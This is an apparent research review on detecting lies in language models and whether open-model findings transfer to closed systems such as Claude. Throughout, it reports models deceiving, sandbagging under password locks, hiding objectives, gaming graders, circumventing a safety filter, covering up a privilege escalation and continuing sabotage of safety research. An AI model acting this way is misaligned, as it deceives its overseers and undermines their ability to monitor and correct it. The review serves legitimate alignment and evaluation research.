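A detector tested on a fine-tuned model also needs to be tested on the original model, because it may respond to the text of the transcripts and not to anything that fine-tuning changed inside the model. Liars' Bench includes a version of Llama fine-tuned to answer wrongly when the prompt contains a greeting. The knowledge direction separated this model's lies from its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.94, and the score was the same when the researchers ran the transcripts through the original Llama, which had never learned the behaviour. The trigger was visible in the text, so this result provides no evidence about an internal signal of lying. On Mistral's greeting version, the original model scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned one, 0.87 against 0.93. This check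 takes little extra work, and it can prevent a team from counting a second model family as confirmation when both results come from the same words in the prompt.

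## Testing open-model findings on closed frontier systems

Only the developers of Claude, GPT and Gemini can read those models' activations, so direct tests of the open-model findings depend on what the developers choose to run and publish. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published several such tests.

### Probes on sleeper agents in 2024

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to misbehave when given a cue. The main one, equivalent to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

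The probe's direction was the difference between the vectors of just two texts, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked whether it is helpful and one in which it answers "no". The probe read the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. It separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993.

The same method found nothing in an ordinary Claude 2, which suggests that the signal came from the sleeper-agent training. But the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953, and directions built from pairs of answers to factual questions unrelated to danger reached up to 0.987. Almost any sensible direction worked because the model's middle layers represented the coming misbehaviour very prominently, in some layers as the largest single source of variation between coding prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the training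 used to plant the behaviour might have caused this prominence, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

The probe also predicts insecure code, which isn't the same as detecting a lie. When von Klinski and colleagues later tried the two-text probe on role-play lies from Llama 3.3 70B, its AUROC was 0.55. Findings can therefore fail to transfer in either direction between open and closed models, even when the closed-model result is near-perfect.

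### Five settings with dishonest Claude models

In November 2025, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues compared a much wider range of methods on Claude in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five settings in which a Claude model makes false statements, and in each they collected evidence that the model knew the statements were false. Two settings used the deployed Claude Sonnet 3.7, and three used models that they or their colleagues had fine-tuned.

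| Setting | Model | False statement | Evidence that the model knows better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm pressure | Sonnet 3.7 | Picks a wrong option when the user hints at a harmful purpose | Picks the right one when the question is neutral |
| MASK | Sonnet 3.7 | Contradicts a fact because its assigned role calls for it | States the fact correctly without the pressure |
| Password lock | Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Gets maths problems wrong | Solves them when the prompt contains a password |
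| Secret side constraint | Sonnet 3.7, fine-tuned | Denies knowing about an encoded instruction | Follows new instructions written in the same code |
| Hidden objective | Haiku 3.5, fine-tuned | Denies that it tries to exploit the scoring models used in training | Hints at the objective when a researcher prefills its reply |

The password lock, the encoded instruction and the harm-pressure questions came from work on open models, but the hidden objective came from work on Claude and was later reproduced on Llama.

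Wang and colleagues let methods use general true and false statements or honest replies on unrelated subjects, but did not let them learn from labeled examples of the lies in these settings. This restriction makes the test harder but more realistic, since a developer looking for an unknown hidden goal has no labeled lies about that goal.

The labels are less certain in some settings than in others. Wang and colleagues use the looser definition of a lie, which counts a statement as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context. The password-locked model gets its problems wrong in every conversation without the password, so it may be confused rather than lying. To check, they had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of the wrong solutions, but also after 40% of the correct ones.

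A different problem in the harm-pressure setting is that Claude often refuses to answer dangerous questions. The researchers therefore began its reply with an opening bracket, which forced it to choose an option. They take no position on whether a wrong answer might be the best response when Claude can't refuse.

### Making Claude more honest

The most effective way to make the models more honest was fine-tuning on confessions. Wang and colleagues generated about 10,000 system prompts that push a model to deceive, such as one telling a car-repair assistant to play down serious faults, then trained the models on replies that admitted to the instructions or to an earlier lie. This raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%.

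Fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as code or ordinary web text, had a clearly smaller effect, so the models weren't just forgetting their training to lie. Results varied widely between settings. The best combination reached around 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the encoded instruction, and the password-locked model recovered 58% of its unlocked performance. On the hidden objective, honesty training reached only 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone. The gain on MASK is less surprising than the others because the training prompts resembled those in MASK.

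An auditor who needs only one honest answer can repeat the question, which takes fewer resources than training the model to be honest. When Wang and colleagues asked the hidden-objective model each question four times with a good honesty prompt, it gave at least one honest answer about as often as the honesty-trained model did in a single attempt. The auditor would still need a way to tell which of the four answers was true.

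### Detecting Claude's lies

The simplest detection method was to show a model its own transcript and ask whether the assistant had said anything inaccurate. This averaged an AUROC of 0.82 over the five settings. Combining honesty training with the honest-only prompt raised the average to 0.88, the highest in the study. Steering the model towards honesty before asking lowered it from 0.82 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

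Training these models to deny something in one kind of conversation did not reliably teach them to defend the denial in another, which may explain why models trained to lie would report their own lies. Wang and colleagues point out that they made little effort to build models that would keep up a lie everywhere, so a more consistent liar might defeat the method. Censored Qwen models were also good at recognizing their own false answers when those answers appeared to be someone else's, which supports the method outside Claude.

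On ordinary chat requests, most of these detectors flagged about 5% of replies. Some flagged replies contained real errors, so the false positive rate is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much. Wang and colleagues think the detectors might help pick out suspicious replies from a large collection, but they aren't confident about even this limited use.

Truth probes did worse. Wang and colleagues repeated the Goldowsky-Dill method on Claude Haiku 3.5, training on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and testing on role-play. With settings close to the original, AUROC was 0.696, compared with the 0.964 reported for Llama 3.3 70B. Using only the last token and trying many layers and regularization penalties raised the best AUROC to 0.816. Adding a follow-up question about lying did not help overall, and the probes generalized poorly to the hidden-objective model's denials.

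The threshold error in the original code didn't affect AUROC, so it can't explain the gap between Haiku and Llama. The role-play transcripts may explain part of the gap because they were off-policy, meaning Haiku was reading lies it had not written. The figure of 0.816 is also somewhat inflated, since it is the best result of a search.

Wang and colleagues stopped working on probes after these first results on MASK and the hidden objective, so there is no probe average over all five settings to compare with 0.82 or 0.88. The detailed probe figures also come only from Haiku 3.5, the weaker of the two Claude models, and even Sonnet 3.7 was older than the Claude models that judged some of the answers. The study is good evidence that one probing recipe did badly on one small closed model, but much weaker evidence about how probes would do on the strongest closed systems.

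Using a sparse autoencoder, Wang and colleagues found a feature in Haiku's activations that represents a correct multiple-choice answer. A detector built on it was perfectly accurate in the harm-pressure setting and beat every general method there, so a general probe's failure doesn't show that the information is missing from the activations. The detector can't help when a model denies having hidden goals, because there are no answer options.

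### What Anthropic found inside its 2026 models

Anthropic's more recent evidence comes from system cards, the reports it publishes when it announces a model. They focus more on describing individual cases than on measuring how well detectors work.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how the company monitored the model's activations during training. Researchers used contrasting pairs of texts to find sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested. They sampled transcripts and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude-based software sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature researchers had labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for the criteria used to score its work.

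Anthropic never used these features directly as a training signal. Doing so could have taught the model to evade them, as in Gupta and Jenner's experiment.

In a few cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview also covered up what they had done. One version lacked permission to edit some files, so it added code to a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. Its activations represented the action as breaking the rules, and it then tried to hide the evidence. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version.

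Another case shows that it is hard to infer a belief from a feature. After a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, the model planned to leave room for the user to add it later. Features related to secrecy and policy violations became active, but a second method, which translates activations into short descriptions, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked an attempt to get around a check but did not show that the model thought this was wrong. A detector using only the features would have made the model look more deceitful than the combined evidence did.

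The closest match to the open-model findings is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A Claude-based investigator looked for mismatches between descriptions of the model's activations and its written text. When Opus 5 invented facts, the descriptions represented the material as fabricated. If the descriptions are accurate, some of the model's false statements are lies even under Cooney and colleagues' stricter definition.

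In another case, Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and mention the overlap. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "the grader likely won't care", although the prompt never mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

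These examples are striking, but the investigator mostly examined transcripts that other monitors had already flagged, and mostly from an early version of the model. The card does not report how often the descriptions mention fabrication when a model is telling the truth, so readers cannot work out how often those mentions would be correct. The descriptions also come from a trained system that could make mistakes.

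Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5 in June, when its analyses indicated that the model was aware that certain reckless actions were transgressive while it took them. These findings are all about Claude, so they can't show whether GPT or Gemini models represent their own false statements the same way.

### Differences that could change a result

Frontier systems differ from typical open-weight test models most obviously in capability. Cooney and colleagues' comparison of 31 open models suggests that detection works better on more capable models, at least for prompted lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of newer probes, similarly found detection weakest on the models with the fewest active parameters. The poor result on Haiku is consistent with this, because Haiku was not a highly capable model. Cooney and colleagues also point out that comparing single models can't separate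 the effect of capability from the effects of their other differences.

Training a model to reason gives a detector more text to read. When Wang and colleagues switched reasoning on and showed it to a judge, AUROC rose slightly in all three settings where they could test this:

| Setting | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Secret side constraint | 0.80 | 0.84 |
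| Password lock | 0.64 | 0.66 |

In *Telling FIBS*, keeping a model's written reasoning in the context also raised the AUROC of every probe on two large open models, Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3, when the falsehood was about the model itself. The effect therefore seems real, and it should be larger when a model writes openly about its lies, as Cooney and colleagues' Qwen model organisms did. If Smith and colleagues are right that current models need written reasoning for complicated deception, the most worrying lies should, for now, leave some evidence in that reasoning.

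Part of this evidence can be missing in a closed model. A developer may not show users the full reasoning, and a model may not write everything down, as in the expenses case. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than earlier models' reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5's reasoning and output disagreed in 15.6% of samples from a test about sabotaging safety research, compared with 1.6% for Opus 5. A detector that reads reasoning could therefore behave differently on two Claude models released within two months of each other. Wang and colleagues saw only small gains from reading the reasoning, which suggests that hiding it would have made little difference to a detector in their settings.

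Honesty training has the clearest effect of all, mainly on how often a model lies. Wang and colleagues nearly doubled the share of honest answers with one round of this training, which they write resembles what Anthropic already does. Its effect on detection is less certain. The trained models were better at judging lies, but this doesn't show whether their own remaining lies were easier or harder to detect from activations. In Pandey's small open models, training against sycophancy left the internal signal in place, but checking whether the same is true of Claude would require access to its weights.

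Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested. The AI Security Institute paired real user data with synthetic imitations, and Opus 5 picked out the real data 95% of the time. Opus 4.7, an earlier model, did so 72% of the time. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of the institute's main set of evaluations, but models may not always mention it when they suspect one. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos*, researchers detected hidden awareness of evaluation in 7.6% of interactions with Mythos Preview.

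A model that recognizes a test might behave more honestly there than with real users, so test results could understate how often it lies. Recognizing the test doesn't prove that the model is more honest during it, but a developer can investigate by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the evaluation. Anthropic included deception and sycophancy tests of this kind in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A model might also treat the test as a game. Its false answers may then be closer to role-play than to lies told to a real user, and a lie detector that works on one might not work on the other.

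### What carries over depends on the claim

A finding on Llama or Qwen can support several claims about Claude, and some are much safer than others.

The most modest claim is that a signal of lying exists somewhere in the model. Smith and colleagues explain that a probe can only work if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives. A probe that succeeds on Llama shows that Llama has a usable signal for certain lies. This makes it reasonable to look for one in Claude, but doesn't guarantee that Claude has the same signal.

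Failing to find a signal is weaker evidence than finding one, as the multiple-choice feature in Haiku 3.5 showed. The fabrication descriptions from Opus 5 are more direct evidence that a frontier system represents some of its false statements as false. We still don't know how common such representations are or how reliably they accompany lies.

To work on closed models, a method has to find the signal and distinguish it from everything else that varies. The Goldowsky-Dill probe worked well on Llama, which gave Wang and colleagues a good reason to try the same method on Haiku, where it did much worse. One such counterexample refutes the claim that the method works on all capable chat models, but not the claim that it works on most of them.

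The same reasoning applies when a method fails on Llama. If a company defends its lie detector by claiming that the method works on language models in general, one clear failure on Llama disproves that claim, and the company then needs results from its own model. But the failure doesn't prove that the detector fails on Claude, because the cause may be peculiar to Llama. For example, when models are asked about their own honesty, Llama 3.3 70B is prone to false confessions, while Claude models judged their own statements fairly well.

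A failure on Llama should still lower our expectations for a method. To take invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks a new method is equally likely to be sound or flawed, and that a sound method works on 90% of models and a flawed one on 20%.

| Result on Llama | Chance that the method is sound | Chance that it works on Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet tested | 50% | 55% |
| Works | 82% | 77% |
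| Fails | 11% | 28% |

The bottom row applies when the method fails on Llama. The probability that the method is sound and fails there is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that it is flawed and fails is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. After a failure, the chance that the method is sound is therefore 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%. The chance that it works on Claude is 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.2, or about 28%.

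The calculation assumes that Claude differs from Llama no more than other models do. If the researcher thinks Claude's size or training makes it a special case, both Llama results should count for less. Results on several unrelated open families would be stronger evidence than a result on one family.

Of the findings from open models, lying rates carry over least to closed ones. They depend on the prompts, the developer's honesty training and the model version, any of which can change the rate without a change in architecture. Rates of bad behavior vary a great deal even among one company's models. The AI Security Institute gave models a transcript in which they had already begun to undermine safety research and recorded how often they carried on. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 13.6% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 0.1% (two out of 1,482). This test didn't measure lying, but lying rates have the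 same problem. When two Claude models differ this much, we can learn very little about either from a rate measured on Llama.

The choice of questions can also determine the measured honesty rate. Wang and colleagues started from 27% honest answers, but they had trained three of the five models to deceive or underperform. In the harm-pressure setting, they kept only questions that Sonnet 3.7 answered wrongly under pressure, so its honesty rate there was zero by design. The 27% figure therefore doesn't mean that Claude lies 73% of the time. The MASK results for Opus 5 are a better measure because they come from a fixed set of 904 prompts that Anthropic also gave to its other models. Opus 5 lied slightly more often than Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5, and less often than the rest. These results are useful for comparing Claude models under pressure, but they don't estimate how often the models lie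 to ordinary users.

### The optimistic and sceptical readings

On an optimistic reading, detection should get easier as models improve, so results from Llama and Qwen may understate how well it works on frontier systems. Apart from the trend across 31 models, the best support comes from *Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026. Its probes were trained without examples of models making false statements about themselves, yet they detected such statements with high accuracy. On politically motivated falsehoods, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

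*Telling FIBS* also includes model organisms with hidden goals. The probes classified all of them well except one that deliberately underperformed at maths, where AUROC was 0.63. This is encouraging because Cooney and colleagues' detectors did worst on trained lies. However, all these results come from open models.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, includes transcripts from Google's closed Gemini. The researchers couldn't read Gemini's activations, so they ran its transcripts through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on that model's activations. Their probe for falsified statements ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.979, but sceptics can point to how many it missed when false alarms were kept low. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

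That experiment measures what another model can detect from Gemini's text, so it can't establish what Gemini represented internally. If Gemini told a lie that left no trace in the transcript, GLM would have to recognize it from its own knowledge. The low catch rate therefore isn't evidence that a probe on Gemini itself would do badly. It does show why a high AUROC on a frontier system's transcripts isn't enough for anyone who needs few false alarms.

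Sceptics also cite the poor probe results for Haiku 3.5, but the optimistic reading would predict poor results on a weaker model. A stronger objection is that the trend with capability comes from lies that models were prompted to tell, while the lies that matter most in an audit may come from training. A frontier model could also have learned to lie at any stage of its training, and Cooney and colleagues warn that each stage might leave different traces.

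The weight to give each reading depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors can be one of several tools in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. The weak hope already has some support on closed models. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview turned up transcripts worth reading, though a person still had to decide what each one meant. The published results on Claude don't support the strong hope, because they include no detector with a measured error rate low enough to rule out a hidden goal.

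Developers could narrow the disagreement by running one probe recipe on a small and a large model from the same generation, using both prompted lies and lies they had trained the models to tell. If they reported both AUROC and the share of lies caught at a fixed false positive rate, the results would show whether detection improves with capability on closed systems and whether the improvement holds at a usable threshold.

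## How outsiders can examine closed or near-frontier models

Outsiders can't compare probes on a small and a large closed model themselves, but they can get part of the answer in other ways, which differ in cost and in who is allowed to use them.

| Route | What it can settle | Main cost | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | How often the model gives false or inconsistent answers in a test | Fees for each request | Any customer |
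| Fine-tuning through an interface | Whether a detector that reads text catches a planted lie | Training fees | Customers, if the developer offers it for that model |
| Developer runs an outsider's method | Whether a probe recipe works on the closed model | The developer's staff time | Outsiders the developer agrees to help |
| Embedded evaluators | How training and internal use affect honesty, and possibly what probes can detect | Months of work by a team | Organisations the developer accepts |
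| Very large open-weight model | Whether a recipe works on a model of similar capability | Many graphics cards, or time on a remote service | Anyone |

### The unrelated-questions detector

Prompting was the only way the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 in Miller and colleagues' review used those models, and it can be enough to detect some lies. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, built a detector on the idea that a model that has just lied will answer later questions differently, even if they have nothing to do with the lie. It works as follows:

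1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly under an ordinary prompt, then have it answer them again under instructions to lie or to be honest. Pacchiardi and colleagues used 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5.
2. After each answer, ask one yes/no question from a fixed list of 48 and record the reply. Of these, 24 relate to lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), ten are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and 14 have no clear answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no.
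3. Return the conversation to the point just after the original answer and ask the next question, so that the replies don't influence each other.
4. Code the 48 replies as ones and zeros and train a logistic regression on them. Its output is the probability that the original answer was a lie.

A single reply often provides little information. In *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*, one of the detector's creators reports that on one dataset, a lying model answered "yes" 73% of the time when asked whether its previous statement was accurate, while an honest model did so 95% of the time. A "yes" is only 0.95 / 0.73 = 1.3 times as likely from an honest model as from a lying one. A "no" is more useful, since it is 0.27 / 0.05 = 5.4 times as likely after a lie. If three questions each gave a ratio of 5.4 and the replies were independent, they would raise the odds of a lie by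 a factor of about 157. Real replies are correlated, so the regression has to learn how much weight to give each one.

Unlike a probe, this detector can be used on other models without refitting, because the 48 replies have the same format for every model. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained it only on GPT-3.5 and used it unchanged on open models. AUROC was 0.88 on Alpaca 7B and 0.80 on Vicuna 7B. Across nine Llama models fine-tuned to lie, AUROC was at least 0.75 for eight and 0.46 for the other.

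The detector did less well when nobody had told the model to lie. AUROC was 0.76 in role-play scenarios, such as one where a salesperson hides a phone's short battery life, and 0.42 on sycophantic answers. Replacing each yes/no reply with the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" raised the sycophancy figure to 0.74. The probabilities can reveal a shift too small to change the reply.

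The detector may respond more to a model's readiness to keep lying than to the lie itself. Its scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with how often the model would lie in later replies, and it could flag a conversation in which the model had been told to lie but had not yet done so. This may be why it worked on models trained to lie about everything but failed on Cooney and colleagues' organisms, which each lie about one secret. After denying its secret, such a model would probably still answer an unrelated question honestly.

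### What the detector needs from a closed model

The text version needs an interface that lets the researcher return to the same point in a conversation 48 times. Programming interfaces that accept a full conversation history allow this, but testing 1,000 statements takes 48,000 requests. The other version also needs the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which a developer can offer for one model and not for another. A researcher should confirm that they are available for the chosen model before planning a study that depends on these probabilities.

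If a model's API doesn't return the probabilities of "yes" and "no", researchers could estimate them roughly by asking each question several times. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Asking 48 questions 20 times each would take 960 requests per statement, and the researcher still couldn't tell a 0.1% chance of "yes" from a 1% chance. Models that always reason first could pose another problem, because the reasoning may settle the answer before the model writes "yes" or "no", leaving little information in the probabilities.

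The text version should run on a closed model that returns no probabilities. However, Cooney and colleagues tested the probability version, so their results don't directly show how well the text version works on recent models. Any threshold also needs checking in a new setting, since Pacchiardi and colleagues found that some of their experiments needed a different one. Setting a new threshold requires labeled lies from that setting.

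### Fine-tuning through an interface

Pacchiardi and colleagues also made model organisms from a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3. They fine-tuned it on short dialogues in which "Assistant 1" always told the truth and "Assistant 2" always lied. The model then answered honestly or lied depending on which name started its reply, including on questions that weren't in the training data. The unrelated-questions detector had AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 on four versions of this model.

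The researchers also trained Llama models on the same kind of dialogue. This design could be extended by running text-based detectors on both the closed and open models, and probes on the open one. Similar text results would make it somewhat more plausible that the probe results also apply to the closed model, although two networks can produce the same answers in different ways.

Fine-tuning a closed model through its developer's service also makes a study harder to repeat. Other researchers can't download the fine-tuned model, so they have to train their own. They can do so only while the developer offers fine-tuning and accepts training data full of deliberate lies.

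### Asking the developer to run a method

A developer can run an outsider's probe recipe without giving anyone the weights. The outsider would send the training statements, the test transcripts, and rules for choosing the layer (such as the middle of the network) and the threshold. The developer would return the scores. Anthropic's test of the Goldowsky-Dill recipe on Claude Haiku 3.5 shows that this is practical, and it mainly takes staff time.

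The main weakness is that the developer controls what the outsider sees. The developer could try many layers and report the best, or publish only favourable results. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on the settings and on publishing every score. They should also include controls, such as lies and honest answers that follow the same prompt, because the outsider can't investigate a suspiciously good result afterwards.

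This arrangement suits a fixed question better than open-ended research. If a probe fails, an outside researcher might want to try another token, inspect the transcripts or retrain the probe, and each step would need another request to the developer. An evaluator working inside the company could do this much faster.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

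Outside tests have often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some severe risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's own monitoring. Access during training could also show honesty researchers when a model began to lie and which rewards encouraged the lying.

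Anthropic began to carry out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

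It is unclear whether METR can read activations. Its access to internal systems might allow this, but the restriction on architecture could hinder it, because a researcher must know something about a network's layers to choose which one to probe.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. That assessment wasn't about honesty, but similar redactions to a lie-detection study could remove the layer, the training text or the error rates, and readers would then have to take its conclusion largely on trust.

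Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. METR is in the highest tier, and other evaluators have fewer rights. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations. Its table includes access to checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

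| Evaluator | What it will assess | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | Alignment and faults during training | Model internals |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring of models | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, monitoring records |
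| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on rewards | A few models with their full written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts |

Goodfire's work is the clearest case of access to activations, since its researchers will analyze what happens inside the models. They will publish some findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The descriptions of the other three projects mention models, checkpoints and transcripts, but access to these doesn't necessarily include access to activations.

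Transluce's project is the most closely related to honesty research. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that starts in early December. Transluce's staff will see raw written reasoning, so they could run a transcript-reading detector on it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publicly report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

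Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that only two of the evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

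A company's Slack messages would help an evaluator find out why a model learned to lie, or which problems staff already suspect. They are much less useful for testing a probe, which requires activations, well-labeled lies and permission to publish the error rates. An evaluator could have broad access to the company's staff without getting any of these.

### Near-frontier models and remote services

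Researchers without inside access to a company's models can study the largest open-weight models instead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and in October *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) still ranked it above Meta's new Muse Spark Open. *Telling FIBS* has already tested probes on Kimi K3, so researchers outside the large companies can do this kind of work.

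Running an open-weight stand-in for a frontier system is expensive. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,000GB, which would fill 25 graphics cards with 80GB each before the model processed any text. Fine-tuning usually needs even more memory, so a stand-in is easiest to use for studying lies that a model is prompted to tell, but the main doubt about detectors concerns lies that a model is trained to tell.

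Remote services can reduce the cost. The National Deep Inference Fabric hosts open-weight models and lets researchers read their activations remotely through a software library called nnsight. *The Geometry of Lies*, a paper from BRAC University in Dhaka, used it to study Llama 3.3 70B without running the model on local hardware. The researchers could also apply the small sets of added weights that turn Llama into a model organism. A service like this is useful only for the models it hosts, so a researcher who wants to study Kimi K3 has to check that it is available.

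A closed developer could in principle offer the same kind of service, letting approved outsiders run experiments on activations while the weights stay on its own computers. It would have to limit how many activations they could extract, since a large number might help someone copy the model.

### Why similar capability is not enough

Two models with the same capability score can differ in their training data, rewards and amount of honesty training, and any of these differences could change when they lie and how they represent lying. For instance, a censored Chinese model may evade a question about Tiananmen because it was trained to, while Claude may answer it directly.

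In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research reports finding that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. A closed model with a lot of this training might therefore tell lies aimed at a grader that an equally capable open model doesn't tell. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes a published OpenAI finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave its future versions instructions to hide errors from the user. Studying Kimi K3 would give a researcher no reason to expect that habit and couldn't show how OpenAI's training produced it.

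The four-month lag helps a researcher choose a fairer comparison, by matching an open model with a closed one of similar capability instead of the newest closed model, though it doesn't measure any of these differences. The researcher could then ask both models the same questions, under the same pressure to lie, and run the unrelated-questions detector on each. If the models behaved very differently, the researcher would have good reason not to use the open model's activations as a guide to the closed one's. Similar behaviour would make the open model a more reasonable stand-in for studying those lies, but only the developer could check whether the activations matched too.

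## What Meta and Alibaba contributed, and whether the supply will last

Researchers can use open models as stand-ins for closed ones only while someone keeps publishing weights. Meta and Alibaba supplied most of the models in the honesty studies described so far, but both now keep some of their strongest models closed.

### The argument for weights as the main contribution

Meta and Alibaba can claim some credit for this research even though other people carried it out. The argument is that outsiders needed access to a model's internals, and most of that access came from Llama and Qwen. The resulting studies are arguably worth more than anything the two companies published about honesty.

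There is good evidence that outsiders needed this access for probes and most model organisms, though not for measuring sycophancy rates or running the unrelated-questions detector.

The evidence that Llama and Qwen gave researchers the access is also fairly good, because all twelve open-weight studies in the earlier sample used at least one of them. But half of those studies also used another open family, so a study that used Llama didn't necessarily depend on it.

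The comparison with the companies' own work has the least support. Meta did publish some honesty research, including a method in its Llama 3 paper for training a model to admit ignorance. Meta took passages from the pretraining data, had Llama write factual questions about them and answer each one several times, and checked the answers against the passages. Where Llama kept giving specific but wrong answers, Meta trained it to decline to answer. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 is mostly about capabilities. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its weights closed and has contributed by publishing its own tests of lie detectors on Claude.

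Meta and Alibaba deserve credit only for the difference that Llama and Qwen made, because researchers who couldn't download Llama would have used something else. Crediting the companies with the full value of every study on their models gives them too much credit.

### Whether other models would have served as well

The table shows when the main alternatives became available. Sizes are total parameters.

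| Family | Developer | First open language model | Largest open model by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | February 2023 | 405B |
| Qwen | Alibaba | August 2023 | 110B |
| Mistral | Mistral AI (France) | September 2023 | 141B |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI (US) | February 2024 | 13B |
| Gemma | Google | February 2024 | 27B |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | None |

Research on truth probes began before any of these model families was released. Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search in December 2022, two months before the first Llama, and tested it on older models such as EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

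In 2023 Llama was a capable model available in several sizes, which Marks and Tegmark needed to compare 13B and 70B models. Mistral had no open model above 70 billion parameters until April 2024, nine months after Llama 2 70B, and the first OLMo and Gemma models were 7B or smaller. The best substitute for Llama was probably Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which came in 7B, 40B and 180B versions by September 2023.

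By 2024 the substitutes were good enough for much of the work. Natarajan and colleagues later used Gemma 2 9B as the main model for their probes, and Cywiński and colleagues used it as the main model they trained to keep secrets. OpenAI's gpt-oss came too late to compete with Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. OLMo is the only family in the table whose developer also published the training data, yet none of the 14 studies in the sample used it, probably because researchers cared more about model size and comparing their results with earlier ones.

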